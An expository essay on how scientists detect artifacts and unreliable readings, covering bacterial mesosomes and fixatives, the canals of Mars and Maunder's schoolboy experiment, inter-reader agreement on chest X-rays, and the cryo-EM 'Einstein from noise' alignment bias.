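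The structure most like Golgi's network was found in a comb jelly, a transparent marine animal. Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues reported in 2023 that the fibers in part of its nerve net share one continuous membrane, with no synapses between them. The animal also has nerve cells that form ordinary synapses. One such net is enough to refute the claim that every nervous system consists wholly of separate cells, but it is little evidence against the claim that separate cells are typical of the vertebrate brain, which Golgi and Cajal mostly argued about.

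### A bag of membranes in the bacterium

Microbiologists adopted the electron microscope at about the same time. The microscope works only in a vacuum and its electrons cannot penetrate far, so researchers usually fixed the bacteria (killed them and hardened their structure with a chemical such as osmium tetroxide), embedded them in resin and cut very thin sections. In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier saw dense bodies at the edge of a bacterium, near where a new wall was forming between the daughter cells. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James saw a membranous body in the middle of another species and named it the mesosome. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls that Woutera van Iterson, who headed his laboratory in Amsterdam, called such bodies chondrioids because she thought they were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in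 larger cells.

Researchers kept proposing new functions for mesosomes. *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (Higgins and Daneo-Moore, 1974) lists energy production, DNA replication, secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and spore formation among them. Researchers had inferred most of these functions from where mesosomes lay and how many there were in cells doing a particular job. Biochemical evidence was scarce because mesosomes were hard to purify and nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical marker that clearly occurred only in them.

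One of these proposals also had an attractive theory behind it. In 1963 François Jacob and colleagues suggested that bacterial DNA is attached to the cell's membrane, and that the two copies move apart as the membrane between them grows. Antoinette Ryter's sections of *Bacillus subtilis* showed mesosomes in contact with the DNA, and she proposed that a mesosome divides in two and carries the copies apart. *Escherichia coli*, the most studied bacterium, has no mesosomes of this kind, so under Jacob's theory its DNA had to attach directly to the membrane.

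The theory affected what people saw. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a personal recollection by one of her students, describes van Iterson looking at threads of DNA that ran towards the edge of the cell and concluding that they confirmed Jacob's model. Nanninga, in the same laboratory, was skeptical.

### The same cells, fixed and unfixed

Nanninga's doubts came from freeze-fracture, a technique that Hans Moor and colleagues in Zurich had introduced in 1961. A researcher freezes a living specimen, breaks it open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the metal cast. The technique needs no chemical fixative. Frozen yeast cells could still grow after thawing, which is good evidence that freezing had not badly damaged them.

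Nanninga did not oppose the mesosome at first. Nanninga (1968), in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching*, still described its close association with the DNA region in some cells fixed with osmium. But he concluded that mesosomes could not be shown in cells frozen without fixation. They appeared when he fixed the cells with osmium before freezing and fracturing them. The comparison is strong because both groups of cells went through the same imaging procedure and only one had been fixed.

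Nanninga met disbelief and sometimes open hostility when he presented this at conferences. He closed his 1971 paper with the remark that "some care is needed", which he now says was softer than his real opinion. In that paper he left open whether mesosomes exist in living cells but fall apart unless a chemical stabilizes them, or whether the fixative makes them.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore tried to decide between these explanations by counting. They looked at 50 or more cells of another bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*, for each condition, in sections or fractures that passed lengthwise through the middle of the cell.

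| Treatment before imaging | Thin sections with mesosomes | Freeze-fractures with mesosomes |
|---|---|---|
| Glutaraldehyde, another fixative | 78% | 72% |
| Osmium tetroxide | 66–68% | 65% in the best fractures |
| No fixative | not measured | about 5% on average |
| No fixative, chilled, with glycerol added | not measured | 50% |

The two methods agree very well in the first two rows, which shows that they give a similar account of a fixed cell but cannot show that the fixed cell resembles a living one. In the last column, mesosomes drop by about 92% when the fixative is absent.

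The osmium row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cells fixed with osmium usually fractured badly, and according to a note to the counts, most experiments found mesosomes in only 8–14% of these cells. The 65% comes from fractures where the cell's interior looked finely granular. Higgins and Daneo-Moore excluded smeared or streaked fractures, partly because mesosomes rarely appeared there. This is defensible, since one can't expect to find anything in a smear, but it means they judged a fracture's quality partly by whether similar fractures showed the structure they were counting.

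They concluded that mesosomes are real. They suggested that in unfixed cells the break usually goes straight across a mesosome, making it indistinguishable from its surroundings, while fixatives make the break follow its surface. Glycerol supposedly did the same, which would explain the 50%. They tested this idea on the cell's outer membrane and found that neither glycerol nor glutaraldehyde changed how often the break followed the surface there. So they had to assume that mesosome membranes respond differently. This is possible, but they added the assumption after a test had contradicted their explanation.

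Nanninga had suggested that a fixative might create mesosomes by disturbing the cell's metabolism so that extra membrane grows. Higgins and Daneo-Moore ruled this out by showing that fixation stops the making of DNA, RNA and protein almost at once. However, a fixative could also crumple existing membrane without any growth. If so, it is not surprising that glycerol, which also acts on membranes, produced mesosomes without a fixative. Higgins and Daneo-Moore treated the glycerol result as one of their main pieces of evidence, but it was about as likely if mesosomes were real as if they were damage, which gives a likelihood ratio near 1.

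An earlier experiment of theirs had the same weakness. Mesosomes were smaller when they blocked DNA synthesis before fixing the cells, and larger when they blocked protein synthesis. They argued that mesosomes must be real structures because their size responds to the cell's physiology. But an artifact made from the cell's own membrane would respond too. The experiment showed that the image depends on the state of the cell, but testing whether the structure existed before fixation requires changing the fixative.

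In 1976 Manuel Silva and colleagues found that the size and form of mesosomes depended on how the bacteria were fixed, and that osmium made the bacteria leak potassium, a sign of a damaged membrane. In 1981 Hans Ebersold and colleagues compared chemical fixation with rapid freezing and called mesosomes "method dependent artifacts" in their title. Two years later Jacques Dubochet and colleagues froze bacteria so fast that the water in them turned to glass instead of ice crystals, and sliced them without any fixative or stain. They saw no mesosomes either. Most likely, the fixative damages the membrane while it is still fluid, and the membrane folds inwards before it sets.

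Microbiologists can still learn something from the folds. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports growing *Bacillus subtilis* for 12 hours with or without diaphorin, which harms it. Structures resembling mesosomes were frequent in the treated cells and inconspicuous in the controls. The paper accepts that mesosomes are artifacts of fixation, but infers from their greater number that diaphorin had altered the membrane. This inference is sound as long as both groups were prepared the same way.

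### The Golgi apparatus, suspected and then confirmed

Golgi's silver stain produced another disputed structure, which turned out to be real. In 1898 he described a dark network around the nucleus inside nerve cells. Others found something similar in many kinds of cell, but its shape varied with the stain and the animal, the staining often failed, and the network was usually not visible in living cells. Cytologists disagreed for half a century over whether it was part of the cell or a deposit. As late as 1949, Palade and Albert Claude argued that it was an artifact, formed when fatty material in the cell swelled and rearranged itself during preparation.

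Anyone who judged the two structures by how suspicious they looked would have doubted the Golgi apparatus, which is real, and accepted the mesosome, which is an artifact. In the 1960s the mesosome had a crisp outline, a regular position and a theory that depended on it, whereas the Golgi apparatus had for decades appeared as an irregular smudge. Electron micrographs in the 1950s showed the Golgi apparatus as a neat stack of flattened sacs, but they came from osmium-fixed cells, as did the pictures of mesosomes.

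Evidence about what the Golgi apparatus does made the difference. Biochemists broke cells open, spun the pieces in a centrifuge and recovered the stacks, which contained enzymes that attach sugars to proteins. In the 1960s Marian Neutra and Charles Leblond gave animals radioactive sugar and found it first in the Golgi apparatus and then in the mucus that the cells released. A crumpled membrane would not explain that sequence. Palade's own laboratory traced newly made proteins through the same region. Later, cell biologists found that a drug, brefeldin A, disperses the apparatus within minutes and blocks the release of proteins, and that the stacks form again when the drug is washed out.

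The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* draws a similar contrast, saying that nobody ever isolated mesosomes, while biologists can recover nuclei and mitochondria more or less intact. The claim about mesosomes is too strong as stated. Higgins and Daneo-Moore cite a study that found that mesosome membranes differed in chemical composition from the cell's main membrane, so somebody had obtained a sample they took to be mesosomes. But without a marker unique to mesosomes, it was hard to tell what such a sample contained.

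### What agreement between methods is worth

The mesosome became a test case for philosophers because so many methods had seemed to support its existence. The classic successful argument from robustness concerns Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin assembled thirteen ways to determine it, and their results agreed. If atoms did not exist, it would be a remarkable coincidence for thirteen unrelated procedures to go wrong by the same amount.

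Likelihood ratios show both why this works and when it fails. Suppose methods A and B both show a structure. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

LR = [P(A | real) / P(A | not real)] × [P(B | real) / P(B | not real)]

Suppose methods A and B each show a structure 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not. Each positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and if the methods err independently, the two together have a ratio of 81. Now suppose A and B are microscopes looking at cells from the same bath of fixative. The fixative preserves a real structure 90% of the time and produces a false one 10% of the time, and both microscopes accurately show whatever is in the fixed cell. The chance that both show a false structure is then 10%, not 1%, and the joint ratio is still 9, so the second microscope adds no evidence about the living cell. Much the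 same is true of two displays of a language model that both start from the same sparse autoencoder.

The methods therefore have to be independent at the step where the error might enter. The Encyclopedia distinguishes two senses of independence: the methods may use different physical processes, or their results may rest on different theoretical assumptions. Thin sections and freeze-fractures of fixed bacteria shared the fixative, which was the source of the error, although they look independent in both senses because one involves resin and a knife and the other ice and a metal cast.

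### Why microbiologists gave the mesosome up

Nicolas Rasmussen, a historian of science, argued in 1993 that the episode counts against robustness. *Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994) summarizes his argument that microscopists spent 15 years reading pictures from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes, then decided that the preparations had produced the mesosomes. He also thought their reasoning was circular, because they judged experiments by whether the results came out right. According to a publisher's description of his book *Picture Control*, Rasmussen holds more generally that matters of scientific fact are settled only through agreement on standard methods of inquiry.

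The 1974 paper gives Rasmussen's account a good deal of support. One of its two closing reasons for believing in mesosomes was that they appeared in about the same places in fixed cells and in unfixed cells with glycerol. This argument from agreement led to the wrong answer. The paper also responded to a 92% drop in observed mesosomes by explaining why freeze-fracture would miss them, so the expected result was influencing how the method was judged. Rasmussen's account explains later events less well. If agreement on a standard settles a fact, we still need to explain why microbiologists moved to rapid freezing, and they had reasons unrelated to mesosomes, such as the yeast that kept growing after being frozen.

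The philosopher Sylvia Culp read more widely in the same literature and drew the opposite conclusion. In her view, microscopists did use robustness and were right to, because the more robust body of data in the end did not support the mesosome. This was a fair description of the evidence by 1983, when freeze-fractures, frozen sections and experiments on fixation all counted against the mesosome. But most of the negative results relied on rapid freezing, just as the positive ones relied on chemical treatment. Deciding which body of data was more robust would require weighing one set of overlapping methods against another, and the Encyclopedia objects that no defender of robustness has supplied such a measure. In the early 1970s, when people had to choose, counting the methods on each side would have favored the mesosome.

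Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejected Culp's account and proposed "reliable process reasoning" instead. On this view, scientists trust a picture to the extent that they have reason to think the process that made it is faithful. Microbiologists believed in mesosomes while they trusted chemical fixation, and stopped once experiments showed how it affects membranes. The philosopher Marcel Weber gives a simpler version, in which microbiologists established that the fixative caused the mesosome.

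This fits the experiments that mattered most. Nanninga changed the fixative and kept the imaging the same, and Silva varied the fixation and measured the damage. Neither needed to count how many methods agreed. But Hudson also holds that agreement between methods played no part in the scientists' judgments, and Higgins and Daneo-Moore are a counterexample. They used agreement both to check freeze-fracture against thin sections and to argue that mesosomes exist. They also reasoned about reliability when they said that an unfixed mesosome is invisible if the fracture runs straight across it, so the side that turned out to be wrong reasoned this way too.

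The case for trusting freezing also seems to rely partly on agreement. Frozen cells can survive, and frozen and fixed preparations agree about many other structures, including the outer membrane. In a later paper, Culp made the related point that scientists judge an instrument by its data and the data by the instrument, and that independent methods offer a way out of that circle.

Hudson later extended his case against robustness into a book, arguing that once the best method has produced a result, results from less reliable methods can be safely ignored. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objected in *Seeing Things*, his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that this throws evidence away. If one small randomized trial found that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, but ten large studies of a somewhat weaker kind found that it raises the risk by 1%, a doctor should surely not ignore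 the ten studies. Stegenga thinks the mesosome case shows that robustness is useful but fallible.

Hudson's rule would have led to the right answer in 1974, when the best available method, freeze-fracture of unfixed cells, showed hardly any mesosomes. But microbiologists could not simply apply the rule, because they were still arguing about whether this method was the best or missed something that other methods revealed.

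## The canals of Mars and chest X-rays

Nanninga tested a fixative by comparing cells that had gone through it with cells that had not. Researchers can test the people who look at images in a similar way, by showing them something with known contents and recording what they report. In 1902 and 1903 the astronomer Walter Maunder and a colleague, J. E. Evans, tested schoolboys this way to find out whether astronomers might be drawing canals on Mars that did not exist. In the 1940s a group of American doctors set out to compare kinds of X-ray film and ended up measuring how reliably they themselves read the films.

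### Lines on Mars

In 1877, when Mars was unusually close to Earth, the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli drew the planet with a network of narrow dark lines across its bright regions. He called them *canali*, which can mean natural channels, but English writers translated the word as "canals". Over the next few decades many observers drew such lines, while others with good telescopes saw none. Percival Lowell, a wealthy American who founded an observatory in Arizona in 1894, mapped hundreds of the lines and argued that intelligent Martians had dug canals to carry water from the polar caps.

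Even through a large telescope, Mars is a small disc that shimmers as the air moves, and its fine detail is visible only for a moment at a time. The evidence for canals therefore consisted of drawings, usually by people who knew what earlier maps showed.

In 1903 Evans and Maunder, in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the “Canals” observed on Mars*, listed three ways an honest observer might draw lines that weren't there. The painter and astronomer N. E. Green thought the lines were edges between regions of slightly different shade. Maunder had suggested that the eye adds up details too small to see separately. B. W. Lane's experiments implied that the outlines of the planet's large dark areas were enough to suggest canals.

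### Schoolboys and a distant disc

The boys came from the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, and most were between twelve and fourteen. None knew what Mars looks like through a telescope or that anyone was arguing about its appearance. About twenty at a time sat at measured distances, usually between 17 and 38 feet, from a drawing of the planet up to six inches wide. Each had a sheet with an empty circle to fill in. Evans and Maunder told them to draw everything they could see and were sure of, and did not mention lines.

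For the fullest series, Evans and Maunder copied the dark areas from one of Schiaparelli's drawings but left out his canals. They added small irregular marks at random and a few winding, river-like ones. The boys drew 147 canals in their 55 drawings of this disc.

| Distance in whole feet | Drawings | Canals per drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 17 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 19 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 23 | 9 | 4.0 |
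| 25 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 28 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 33 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 37 | 11 | 1.3 |

The nearest boys began to see the marks as they were, and most of the farthest boys saw no trace. The boys in between, for whom the marks were just too small to make out, saw them joined into fine straight lines. The peak is based on only three drawings, but the rise and fall with distance is clear without it.

Another disc had the dark areas but no small marks, and none of the nineteen boys who copied it drew a canal. This disc is a null control, and the result counts against Lane's idea that the outlines are enough to make people see canals. Evans and Maunder also tried a disc with canals drawn on it, and ten of eleven boys copied them without hesitation. So the boys seldom missed real lines and did not invent lines where there was nothing, but they did turn specks into lines.

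Evans and Maunder put great weight on the disc with real canals. A long line stays visible even when it is much narrower than the smallest visible dot, so they reasoned that if Mars had such lines, every observer would see them and there would be no controversy. That conclusion is too strong, because the boys were looking at a still drawing in good light, not at a planet through moving air. The experiment better supports raising the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a careful observer would draw canals if Mars had none. That probability had seemed very low, and the boys showed that it was quite high. This could not prove that the canals were absent, although Evans and Maunder declared them non-existent.

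Lowell's side could point out that different observers had drawn the same canals. But three of the boys drew the same short canal, which was neither on the disc nor, apparently, on Schiaparelli's maps. Evans and Maunder named it "Allen's Canal" after its discoverer. Overall, the boys agreed better about the canals than about the broad features that really were on the disc. (Their canals also often matched ones on maps of Mars, which is less impressive. In one trial, for example, Evans and Maunder had put the dots roughly where the maps showed lakes.)

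Practice did not remove the illusion. Seven boys drew from nearer the front and then moved to the back row, where they saw more canals than the boys who had started there. Memory probably contributed to this, but one of the seven added a canal that he had not drawn before.

### Lowell's reply, the camera and a larger telescope

Lowell dismissed the experiment as the "small boy theory". His main argument was that an illusion of this kind should fade when the view improves, whereas he saw the canals most sharply when the air over Arizona was steadiest. He also cited tests of how far away a person can see a thin wire. Such tests show that an observer would notice a real line, but they don't rule out his seeing lines that aren't there. Lowell's assistant Andrew Douglass had tested for that by looking at artificial planets through a telescope, and had come to suspect that some of the markings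 were illusions. Lowell fired him in 1901, after Douglass criticized his methods in a letter.

The French astronomer Camille Flammarion repeated the classroom experiment with French boys, who drew no canals. This failed replication is weak evidence against the original result, because the Greenwich boys also drew few or no canals when the marks or the viewing distance were wrong.

In 1905 another of Lowell's assistants, Carl Lampland, managed to photograph Mars in some detail. Lowell's report to the Royal Society, *First photographs of the canals of Mars*, describes the aim as making the canals "write their own record on a photographic plate", which expresses the ideal of mechanical objectivity. Lowell thought that the observers did not need this proof but that it would let other scientists judge for themselves.

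Lowell counted dozens of canals on the photographic plates. Some astronomers who examined the plates also saw lines, while others saw nothing they would call a canal. Few people could check the claim from a published copy, because the images of Mars were about a quarter of an inch across and printing destroyed their finest detail. The camera had replaced the person who drew the planet, but somebody still had to interpret marks at the limit of what the image could show. The Greenwich boys had also drawn most of their canals when the detail was at the limit of what they could see.

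If Maunder was right, a good enough view would show irregular detail instead of lines, as it did for the boys near the front. Eugène Antoniadi, who had drawn canals himself, got such a view in September 1909 with the 33-inch telescope at Meudon, near Paris. When the air was very steady, he saw irregular patches and no network of straight lines. Lowell replied that large telescopes suffer more from unsteady air, and that he often got a sharper image by covering part of his lens. This was true but didn't settle the question, so the two sides were now arguing about which instrument to trust, much as microbiologists later argued about freeze-fracture.

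Most astronomers had stopped believing in the canals long before spacecraft could photograph Mars up close. In 1965 the spacecraft Mariner 4 sent back pictures of about 1% of the surface, which showed craters. Mariner 9 mapped nearly all of the planet from orbit in 1971 and 1972 and found no network of canals. Most of the old lines don't correspond to any real feature, though a few roughly follow one, such as a giant canyon.

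### Five readers and 1,256 chest films

Tuberculosis was undoubtedly real, but a trained reader might not find it on an X-ray. By the 1940s health services were X-raying whole populations, and one reading of one small picture often decided whether a person had further tests. The US Veterans Administration wanted to know which of four kinds of picture worked best, from a cheap 35-millimeter image to the full-size film that hospitals used. Carl Birkelo and colleagues took all four kinds for each of about 1,200 people. Five experts met to agree on terms, then read every picture independently. Two or three months later they read the full-size films again.

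The four kinds of picture were about equally good, but the readers differed widely. Yerushalmy (1947), the group's statistician, reports in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* that one reader found signs suggestive of tuberculosis on 56 of the 1,256 full-size films and another found them on 100. A reader identified as N called 59 full-size films positive and missed 27% of these cases on the 35-millimeter images. But on his first pass through the full-size films, he had also missed 22% of the ones he called positive on his second pass, so much of the small pictures' apparent weakness was his own inconsistency.

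Yerushalmy then pooled 20 readings of each person, one by each reader on each kind of picture. At least one reading was positive for 262 people, but all 20 were positive for only 21. He counted a person as positive if at least 11 readings were positive, which gave 62 people. In the 41 of these cases that were not unanimous, about 28% of the readings missed the signs.

Yerushalmy had no independent way to tell who had tuberculosis. He called this a vicious circle, since identifying the positive cases requires one of the tests under examination. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* distinguishes a discrepancy, which is a difference between two readings, from an error, which is a reading that is wrong by an appropriate standard. His figures measure discrepancies, but they also provide some evidence about errors, because when a reader gives two opposite answers about the same film, at least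 one is wrong.

The radiologist Henry Garland published a larger account in 1949. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), a history of the episode, reports that readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. These figures make sense as shares of the films that somebody read as positive. They can't be shares of all the films, because two readers who each call at most 100 of 1,256 films positive can disagree about at most 16% of them. A similar difference in denominators helps explain why *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of 33% for films that contain an abnormality but about 4% in ordinary practice, where many films are normal.

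Radiologists often refused to believe such numbers until they had read a series of films twice themselves. One remedy was double reading, in which two people read each film independently. An editorial published with Yerushalmy's article relayed a suggestion to do this for all survey films. If each reader misses 28% of the subtler cases, and their misses are independent, both will miss only about 8%. The real gain is probably smaller, because some misses have a common cause, such as a rib that hides the shadow from both readers.

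Yerushalmy found in 1950 that double reading reduced errors, but few services adopted it. Lysen suggests this was partly because of cost and partly because radiologists did not want to hand the work to less qualified staff. When the same doctor did both readings, it was also hard to keep the second independent of the first, because doctors remembered doubtful films for months. Some services instead had readers discuss the doubtful films together, which made the results more consistent but meant the readings were no longer independent.

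### Agreement beyond chance

In the largest early test of double reading, which came from surveys in Los Angeles and Dallas, physicians re-read 208,555 films three to five years after the first reading. Enterline and Kordan reported the results in 1958 in *A Controlled Evaluation of Mass Surveys for Tuberculosis and Heart Disease*.

| | Second reading positive | Second reading negative |
|---|---|---|
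| First reading positive | 3,974 | 3,670 |
| First reading negative | 3,638 | 197,273 |

The two readings agree on 96.5% of the films, but only 52% of the films that were positive the first time were positive again. Raw agreement is high mainly because almost all the films looked normal. Two readers who called films positive at random, at these low rates, would also agree nearly every time.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that corrects for this:

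κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, the first reading called 3.67% of the films positive and the second called 3.65% positive. By chance, both would be positive for 0.0367 × 0.0365 of the films, or 0.1%, and both negative for 0.9633 × 0.9635, or 92.8%. Expected agreement is therefore about 93.0%, and

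κ = (0.965 − 0.930) / (1 − 0.930) = 0.50

So the readers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. More recent readers don't always do better. In *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays*, radiologists in Colombia used a standard form to read films of 278 children. Their agreement was 91.3%, with a kappa of 0.51.

Kappa has limits that matter for other kinds of image. It depends on how common the positive cases are, so the same readers could have a higher kappa in a hospital ward than in a survey. A low kappa also doesn't show why people disagree. *Observations on the Results of Multiple Readings of Chest Films* (Felson, Morgan and colleagues, 1973) traced disagreement about coal miners' lungs partly to poor films and to readers inexperienced with the classification system. More importantly, a high kappa would not have exposed a shared illusion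 such as Allen's Canal.

Enterline and Kordan checked the readings against deaths, which was a better test than agreement. People whose films were positive at the first reading had been referred for diagnosis, while people whose films were positive only at the second had received a satisfactory report. Among those whose films suggested tuberculosis, about 3.1% of the first group died over the next few years, against 4.7% of the second, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Missed treatment for tuberculosis can hardly account for the gap, because only one of the 97 deaths was due to that disease.

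### Hits and false alarms

When researchers know the right answers, they can measure how accurate a reader is instead of how much readers agree. A reader's hit rate is the share of diseased cases they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases they flag. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio of a positive reading.

*Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* compares radiologists in Chinese township health centers with a program, JF CXR-1, on about 3,700 chest X-rays. The standard was an expert panel's opinion, so even here the right answers are not fully independent of human readers. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the published rates.

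| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of "tuberculosis" | Likelihood ratio of "no tuberculosis" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local radiologists | 33% | 0.7% | 46 | 0.68 |
| JF CXR-1 | 92% | 5.5% | 17 | 0.08 |

The radiologists gave the same answer as the panel on 98% of the films, although they missed two-thirds of the tuberculosis cases. A radiologist's report of tuberculosis was strong evidence, stronger than a positive result from the program, but a report of no tuberculosis barely changed the odds.

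A reader can always get more hits by accepting more false alarms. Ten radiologists read 150 mammograms, 27 of them from women with confirmed breast cancer and the rest from women who still had no sign of it three years later. Depending on the radiologist, they recommended immediate further tests for 74% to 96% of the women with cancer and 11% to 65% of the women without it. The radiologists differed partly in skill and partly in how cautious they were.

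To separate the two, researchers ask readers how confident they are instead of asking for a yes or no. They then calculate the hit and false-alarm rates for every possible cut-off and plot one against the other as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A bold reader and a cautious reader of equal skill fall at different points on the same curve, while a more skilled reader has a higher curve. Lee Lusted, who volunteered as a reader in Garland and Yerushalmy's studies when he was a trainee, introduced the method to radiology in 1971, according to *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists’ performance by visual search task*. The same article notes that the method needs images of borderline difficulty, so somebody has to select them, and the score may not carry over to everyday work.

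*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* uses a simpler summary, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. On the Chinese figures, d′ is about 2.0 for the radiologists and 3.0 for the program. By this measure, the program was better at telling the films apart, not just more likely to flag them.

### What experts see that novices cannot

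Radiologists disagree with one another, but they also see things on an X-ray that most people cannot. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists chest films for a fifth of a second, which is too short to search the image. The radiologists still identified 70% of the abnormal films, compared with 97% when they had unlimited time. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* reviews the theory that grew out of such results, in which experts take in an image as a whole before they examine its parts. In one comparison of ROC curves for chest films, radiologists and lung specialists did better than anesthesiologists, and senior doctors did better than residents, although readers of all kinds were inconsistent when they repeated the task.

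People can acquire some of this skill quickly. *Evaluation of a short training course of chest X-ray interpretation* followed 191 health workers, more than half of them nurses, through three half-days of training in childhood tuberculosis. Their share of correct readings rose from 65% to 80%. The test had no films with abnormalities other than tuberculosis, so part of the gain may come from learning to call any abnormality tuberculosis.

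The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had read chest X-rays as a medical officer in the First World War, used them as an example of knowledge that people have but can't fully put into words. If he was right, we can't require experts to explain a reading before we believe it, and a novice who sees nothing has not refuted them. But Lowell could defend his canals in the same way, and he blamed poor air and poor observers when other people failed to see them.

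Radiologists can learn from their mistakes because a biopsy, an operation or a few years of follow-up shows whether a shadow was a tumor, but nobody could correct an astronomer who drew a canal on Mars. Practice without correction also seems to have made the Greenwich boys more likely to see canals, while the health workers, whose teachers knew what the films showed, read more of them correctly.

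### Checking the reader

The most useful check is therefore to mix images with known answers into the ones a person has to judge. Some of these should lack the target, since a set in which every image contains it can measure hits but not false alarms. No biopsy can confirm what a neuron responds to, so researchers would have to build the known cases themselves. The proportion of targets also matters, because when targets are rare, people tend to raise their threshold for reporting one and miss more of them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most attempts to fix this in the laboratory failed, but that a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help.

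The reader should also not know what anyone else has concluded. Enterline and Kordan had a radiologist review the films that were positive on only one reading, and he confirmed about 86% of them. He did not know which reading had been positive, but he knew that one had, so he could expect to find something in every film. We therefore can't infer from the 86% how often he would have flagged those films if they had been mixed with normal ones.

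Having people read the same images twice takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the right answers. In the Colombian study, one of the three radiologists agreed with his or her own earlier readings only 84% of the time. Even an expert's verdict on a single film can't be more reliable than the expert's consistency allows. Hiding the repeats among new images helps, because doctors may remember films they have already read.

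Finally, someone has to publish the error rates. *External quality assurance of chest X-ray interpretation* describes a program in six countries that selected films every quarter for a second, blind reading. The selection included films that the clinician thought suggested tuberculosis, films the clinician could not read, and 10% of the rest, to catch missed cases. In the first round, disagreement between the two readings ranged from 27% in Sierra Leone to 54% in Côte d'Ivoire, and later fell in three of five countries. An error rate measured on one task may not apply to a similar one. In Greenwich, for example, the boys who copied the main features of the disc most accurately also drew the most canals.

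## The HIV spike protein and pictures averaged out of noise

Researchers can test a computer program the way Maunder tested schoolboys, by giving it pictures whose contents they know. When microscopists fed pure noise to a method for working out protein shapes, it produced whatever they had told it to look for, most famously a photograph of Albert Einstein. In 2013 several leading microscopists argued that a published structure of the HIV spike, the protein the virus uses to enter human cells, might have been produced from noise in the same way.

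### Thousands of faint pictures

In single-particle cryo-electron microscopy, researchers rapidly freeze a thin film of purified protein. Like Dubochet's frozen bacteria, the protein needs no fixative, but the electron beam destroys it quickly, so the dose has to be tiny. *Real space in cryo-EM* explains that because electrons arrive one at a time, a picture made with so few of them is mostly chance variation.

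Averaging many pictures reduces the noise. If N pictures show the same thing and their random errors are independent, averaging shrinks the errors by a factor of √N, so averaging 10,000 pictures reduces the noise a hundredfold. But the frozen molecules, which microscopists call particles, lie in different places and face in different directions, so a program has to line them up first. *Membrane protein structures without crystals, by single particle electron cryomicroscopy* lists the five numbers the program needs for each particle, two for position and three for orientation.

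To find these numbers, the program starts from a rough model, the reference, and calculates how it would look from many angles. It gives each picture the position and orientation that match best, then combines all the pictures into a new three-dimensional map. That map becomes the reference for the next round. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013) explain in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* that the program can fit some of the noise to features of the reference in each round, so that false features gradually build up and become locked into the map.

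Nobody draws anything here, so the procedure may look like mechanical objectivity at its best. Somebody still has to supply the first reference.

### Why Einstein appears

In 2009 Maxim Shatsky and colleagues took 1,000 images of white noise, in which every pixel is an independent random number, and aligned them to a photograph of Einstein. The average of the aligned images, which *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reprints, shows his face. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier simulation in which 128 noise images produced a striking likeness of a reference image made of six discs.

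Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, give the mathematics for a simplified case in which the program can only slide a picture sideways, with whatever leaves one edge coming back at the other. Let x be the reference, a list of d pixel values scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and let n_i be the i-th noise picture. For each possible shift ℓ, the program multiplies the noise by the shifted reference pixel by pixel and adds up the products. The result, ⟨n_i, T_ℓ x⟩, is large when bright pixels in the noise happen to fall where the shifted reference is bright. The program takes the shift R_i with the largest result, slides the noise picture back by that amount, and averages all M pictures:

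R_i = the shift ℓ that maximizes ⟨n_i, T_ℓ x⟩

x̂ = (1/M) Σ T_(−R_i) n_i

The match between this average and the reference is ⟨x̂, x⟩. Sliding two pictures by the same amount does not change how well they match, so

⟨x̂, x⟩ = (1/M) Σ max_ℓ ⟨n_i, T_ℓ x⟩

At any fixed shift, the match between noise and reference averages zero, but the program keeps the best match for each picture. Suppose there are two shifts, with matches a and b. The larger match is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. The first part averages zero and the second is positive whenever a and b differ, so the larger match is positive on average, and adding more shifts can only raise it. Balanov and colleagues use this to prove that the average of the aligned pictures will correlate positively with the reference for essentially any noise that averages zero.

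With 1,000 shifts and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the best match is about 3.2σ on average, provided the reference does not resemble shifted copies of itself. That figure stays the same however many pictures go into the average, while the rest of the noise cancels. For a reference of 1,000 pixels, the approximate correlations are:

| Noise pictures averaged | Correlation with the reference |
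|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 |

Without the alignment step, the correlation would stay within a few hundredths of zero. With it, more data makes the illusion sharper, although more data usually makes an illusion fade. The procedure produces a portrait of Einstein whether or not his image was in the data, so the likelihood ratio of the finished portrait is close to 1.

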